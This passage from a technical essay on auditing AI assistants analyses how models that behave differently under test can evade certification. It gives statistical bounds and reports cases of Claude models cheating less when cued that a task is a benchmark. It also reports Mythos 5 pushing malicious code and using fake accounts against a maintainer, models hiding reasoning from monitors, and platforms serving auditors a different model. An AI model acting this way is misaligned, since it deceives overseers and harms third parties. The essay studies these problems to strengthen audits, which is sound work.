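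In Schultzberg's simulation, developers start to find changes that raise the score without helping users. The share of harmful releases rises to 31%, and a monitor on the remaining experiments detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company also runs experiments on a random 40% of the updates it would have released on the score alone, it detects the problem in 96% of runs.

The same applies to an assistant whose reviewers check only the conversations that a scorer flags. If the scorer starts to miss a new kind of violation, the number of confirmed violations falls and the assistant appears to improve. To detect this, people also have to label a random sample of the conversations that the scorer passed.

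## Models that behave differently under audit

Even with perfect labels, an audit finds only the violations that the assistant commits in the audited sample, and it may commit them less often there than in use. The situations that lead to violations may be rare in the audit, as can happen with hand-picked prompts, or the assistant may respond to signs that it is being tested. In both cases, the auditor samples from a different behaviour distribution than the one users encounter, and in the worst case no amount of audit data reveals the difference.

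### How much an audit can miss

Suppose the auditor takes prompts from a test suite instead of the log. Consider two assistants that respond identically except to certain *trigger* inputs, where the first behaves well and the second commits violations. Triggers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the audit's prompts. Now imagine sending the same $m$ randomly drawn prompts to both assistants, using the same random numbers to generate the answers. The two sets of answers can differ only if at least one prompt is a trigger, which happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The total variation distance between the two samples is therefore no larger than this, and for any test with level $\alpha$,

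$$\text{power} \ \le\ \alpha + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, 300 prompts and a level of 5%, the power is at most 31%. The table gives this limit for other cases at the same level.

| Triggers among the audit's prompts | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31% | no limit | no limit |
| 0.01% | 8% | 31% | no limit |
| 0.001% | 5.3% | 8% | 31% |
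| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, a large enough audit can succeed, since about $3/\varepsilon$ prompts have a 95% chance of including a trigger. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the two samples have the same distribution. No pair is harder to tell apart, so the two assistants are a least-favourable pair. By the Kraft–Le Cam theorem, the two error probabilities then sum to at least 1. For example, a rule that certifies the good assistant 93% of the time also certifies the bad one 93% of the time.

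The certificate based on 5,000 conversations is vulnerable well before $\varepsilon$ reaches zero. Suppose an assistant always commits a violation on a trigger and otherwise does so 0.1% of the time, and that triggers make up 2% of real use but only 0.01% of the audit's prompts. Its violation rate in real use is 2.1%, seven times the rate that counts as unacceptable. Its rate in the audit is 0.11%, so it obtains a certificate 89% of the time.

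Tests deliberately exclude situations in which the model could do real damage. After one of its own tests went wrong, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) stressed that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model misbehaves. If a model acts badly only when it can tell that real damage is possible, then $\varepsilon$ is zero in every safe test.

### Srivastava's bounds on estimated risk

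The power limit applies to a verdict. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how accurately an auditor can estimate the risk in use from test answers alone. Let $\delta$ be the share of triggers in real use, and let $L$ be the difference between the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, where harm runs from 0 to 1. With $m$ random test queries, any estimate has an expected error of at least

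$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

for one of the two models. The proof is short. The two true risks are at least $\delta L$ apart, so an estimate on the wrong side of their midpoint is off by at least $\delta L/2$. If each model is equally likely to be the real one, the estimate falls on the wrong side with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m/2$. Multiplying the two gives the bound.

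This argument is correct, and a sharper calculation doubles its lower bound on the auditor's error. An auditor with no information does best by guessing the midpoint, which is off by $\delta L/2$ whichever model is real. For the assistant with triggers in 2% of real use, 5,000 test prompts leave an expected error of at least 0.3 percentage points by Srivastava's formula and 0.6 by the sharper one. Both are larger than the 0.2-point gap between the rates the auditor was trying to distinguish, 0.1% and 0.3%.

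An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers might find triggers faster. Srivastava therefore scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that each new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one however the auditor chooses it. The expected error is then at least $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, provided the queries cover only a small part of real traffic, as they would for open-ended text. This bound is much weaker, because triggers scattered at random are as rare in use as in the audit. The bound never exceeds $L/(16m)$, or about 0.001 percentage points for 5,000 queries, which would hardly affect the assistant's certificate. Srivastava also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can misbehave throughout real use and still be indistinguishable from a safe one to any auditor who has realistic computing power and sees only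 its answers to test queries.

Another of the paper's results covers models whose answers to triggers differ only partly from a safe model's. The statement assumes that the two answer distributions are at least a distance $c$ apart, but the proof works only if they are at most $c$ apart. The bound for adaptive queries also falls to zero at $c=1$, where it should match the original bound. For random queries, the result can be fixed by assuming a distance of at most $c$ and replacing $\varepsilon$ with $c\varepsilon$ in the power limit. If an assistant commits violations on only half of the triggers, the limit falls from 31% to 19%.

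These are all worst cases. Srivastava constructs models that are as hard to audit as possible, and warns that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

### Suspicion of a test

Models often suspect that they are being tested. In the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as intended). Suppose such a model committed no violations when this thought occurred to it and had a violation rate of 2% otherwise. Its violation rate under audit would be 0.08%, and the assistant's certifying rule would pass it 98% of the time. If the thought never occurred to it in real use, its violation rate there would be 2%.

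The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently under audit. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A minimax test needs only invariance. If a model suspects a test every time but acts as it always does, the auditor still gets a good sample of its behaviour. Considering that a conversation might be a test is also weaker than believing it is one, and a model that has the same suspicion in most real conversations can't use it to tell them from tests.

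In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise with live internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI later replayed the scenario in simulation and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

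If the model attacked only because it thought no real people were involved, this information should have changed its behaviour, though the model may not have believed it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model's written statements about being in a test were therefore a poor guide to how it would act outside one.

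Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often mentioned that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. The least-favourable pair here is a model that has improved and a model that has learned to recognise the scenario. Both can produce the same results, and further replays of that scenario would not distinguish them.

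### When the suspicion changes behaviour

To measure how signs of a test affect a model's behaviour, a researcher has to vary those signs and keep everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. An auditor whose prompts included such a line would measure about a fifth of the cheating rate that Fable 5.2 shows without it.

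Models can also behave worse under audit. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose.

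An assistant that does worse under audit may set off false alarms or miss a certificate it deserves, but it won't obtain one it doesn't deserve, so this gap threatens an alarm test more than a certifying one. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction and size of the effect, and cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither for Mythos 5.2. The model's system card does report that in 43% of audit transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internals linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. These figures come closer to measuring influence than the 96% does, though a transcript can count even if the choice would have been acceptable either way.

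Counting how often a model mentions a test can also understate its awareness of being tested. In an evaluation of sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from deployment data when prompted to. Models can also reason without writing their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, even when the model wrote out no working. The equivalent figure for the best earlier model was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

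Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the test was simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is harder to use, because the auditor has to rule out that the model would behave badly outside it. That requires an additional assumption, and the main proposals make different ones.

### Sampling real use

The most direct way to prevent this is to draw past conversations at random from the log, as in the assistant's original audit. Nothing in a conversation can reveal whether auditors will later select it, so the assistant can't behave differently for the audit. The minimax test then needs only the extra assumption that the provider hands over a complete and unaltered log. But this kind of audit can detect unacceptable behaviour only after users have encountered it.

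Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test a model before release by taking real conversations with its predecessor, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next answer. They tried this on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. In these conversations, the new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

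For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of the cases where a comparison was possible, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error was for a behaviour that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, which was forecast to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns and occurred 35.2 times. They trace most of the large errors to imperfect copies of the software environment, such as the tools the model can call. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

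If the rate in the audit may differ from the rate in use by a factor of two either way, an acceptable assistant with a rate of 0.1% in use can show 0.2% in the audit, and an unacceptable one with a rate of 0.3% can show 0.15%. The two sets then overlap, and a minimax test cannot separate them at any sample size. To be separable, the limits for acceptable and unacceptable rates would have to differ by more than a factor of four, or more than 25 if the error can be fivefold.

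The extra assumption is therefore a bound on the difference between the violation rates in audit and in use. If that difference is at most 0.05 percentage points, the auditor has to separate 0.15% from 0.25%, which takes about 21,000 conversations instead of 5,000. If it can be as large as 0.1 points, both rates can be 0.2% in the audit, and no number of conversations can separate them. The auditor cannot establish this bound from audit data alone, but can use past releases to support it if they assume that the next model will resemble them.

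The forecasts also have limited coverage. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, programmers' direct access, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so their forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that outside auditors generally can't get private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions. An auditor can also make artificial tests more realistic. AISI simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and the models' output mentioned the possibility of a test much less often there than in the standard version of the testing tool. This makes suspicion less likely to distort the result, but a lower rate of voiced suspicion does not bound the difference between behaviour under audit and behaviour in ordinary use.

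### Prior knowledge that the provider lacks

A company could make its system behave differently under audit by answering the auditor's queries with one model and its users' queries with another. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study whether an auditor can detect this by knowing in advance what honest answers should look like. In their setup, a platform makes yes-or-no decisions about people and counts as fair if it says yes to two groups at the same rate.

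A platform that knows what the auditor expects can choose answers that are both fair and within the expected range, so those expectations give the auditor no protection. The auditor therefore needs a private set of cases with known correct decisions, and flags the platform if its answers differ too much from those decisions.

In the theorem on how often this works, the correct decisions are the centre of a ball, and an honest model lies inside the ball because it fits those decisions reasonably well. The fair models form a flat surface that cuts through the ball away from the centre. A dishonest platform changes as few answers as possible, which moves its model to the nearest point on the surface. The auditor catches the platform if that point is outside the ball. If the correct decisions are themselves perfectly fair, the surface passes through the centre and the auditor never catches a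 dishonest platform.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the honest model is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. With many queries, and with the surface at a fixed proportion of the radius from the centre, the auditor then catches nearly every dishonest platform. That detection rate is an average over the ball, whereas a minimax test is judged by its worst case. The most unfair model in the ball lies directly opposite the surface, on the line through the centre. The fair point nearest to it is the middle of the surface's cut through the ball. Because that point is inside the ball, a platform with this model escapes detection however many queries the auditor sends, so the guaranteed detection rate is zero.

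To get a minimax guarantee from prior knowledge, the auditor has to use evidence from outside the audit to exclude models that behave differently under audit from the unacceptable set. The assistant's refusal limits help only a little. A provider that switched to an extremely cautious model for the audit would probably exceed the 6% refusal limit, but a provider that changed only the few answers that would have been violations would stay within it.

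### Looking inside the model

The power limit applies to auditors who see only a model's answers. Two models that give identical answers under audit can differ internally, so an auditor with access to the internals may be able to tell them apart even when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

An auditor can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment from the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, some of which responded to fake or suspicious content, and steered the model away from them. The steered model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. To use this method in a minimax test, the auditor would have to assume that the steered model behaves at least as badly as the unsteered model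 does in ordinary use. Steering could also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model in other ways. Comparing it with equally strong steering on unrelated features would help to rule that out.

Another approach is a *probe*, a classifier that detects from the model's internal state whether a trigger is active. Srivastava states a theorem on how many samples are needed to estimate the risk in use with a probe, but the proof is wrong. Its correction for the probe's mistakes is meant to give the average harm on triggers, but by the paper's own algebra it gives that harm multiplied by the share of triggers. For example, suppose triggers make up 10% of real use, harm occurs on every trigger and on no other input, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The true risk is 10%, but Srivastava's estimate converges to 1.2%. The theorem also assumes that the auditor has samples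 of real traffic. An auditor who can run the model on those samples and score its answers could estimate the risk without a probe, unless the model detects that the rerun is a test.

An auditor who uses a probe has to assume that its error rate is known, as with any scorer, but this assumption is harder to justify here. A minimax guarantee requires the probe's sensitivity to hold for every model in the unacceptable set. Researchers can measure sensitivity on models they have trained to hide bad behaviour. If a probe catches 95 of 100 such models, the auditor still has to assume that it would work as well on a model that learned to hide bad behaviour in ordinary training.
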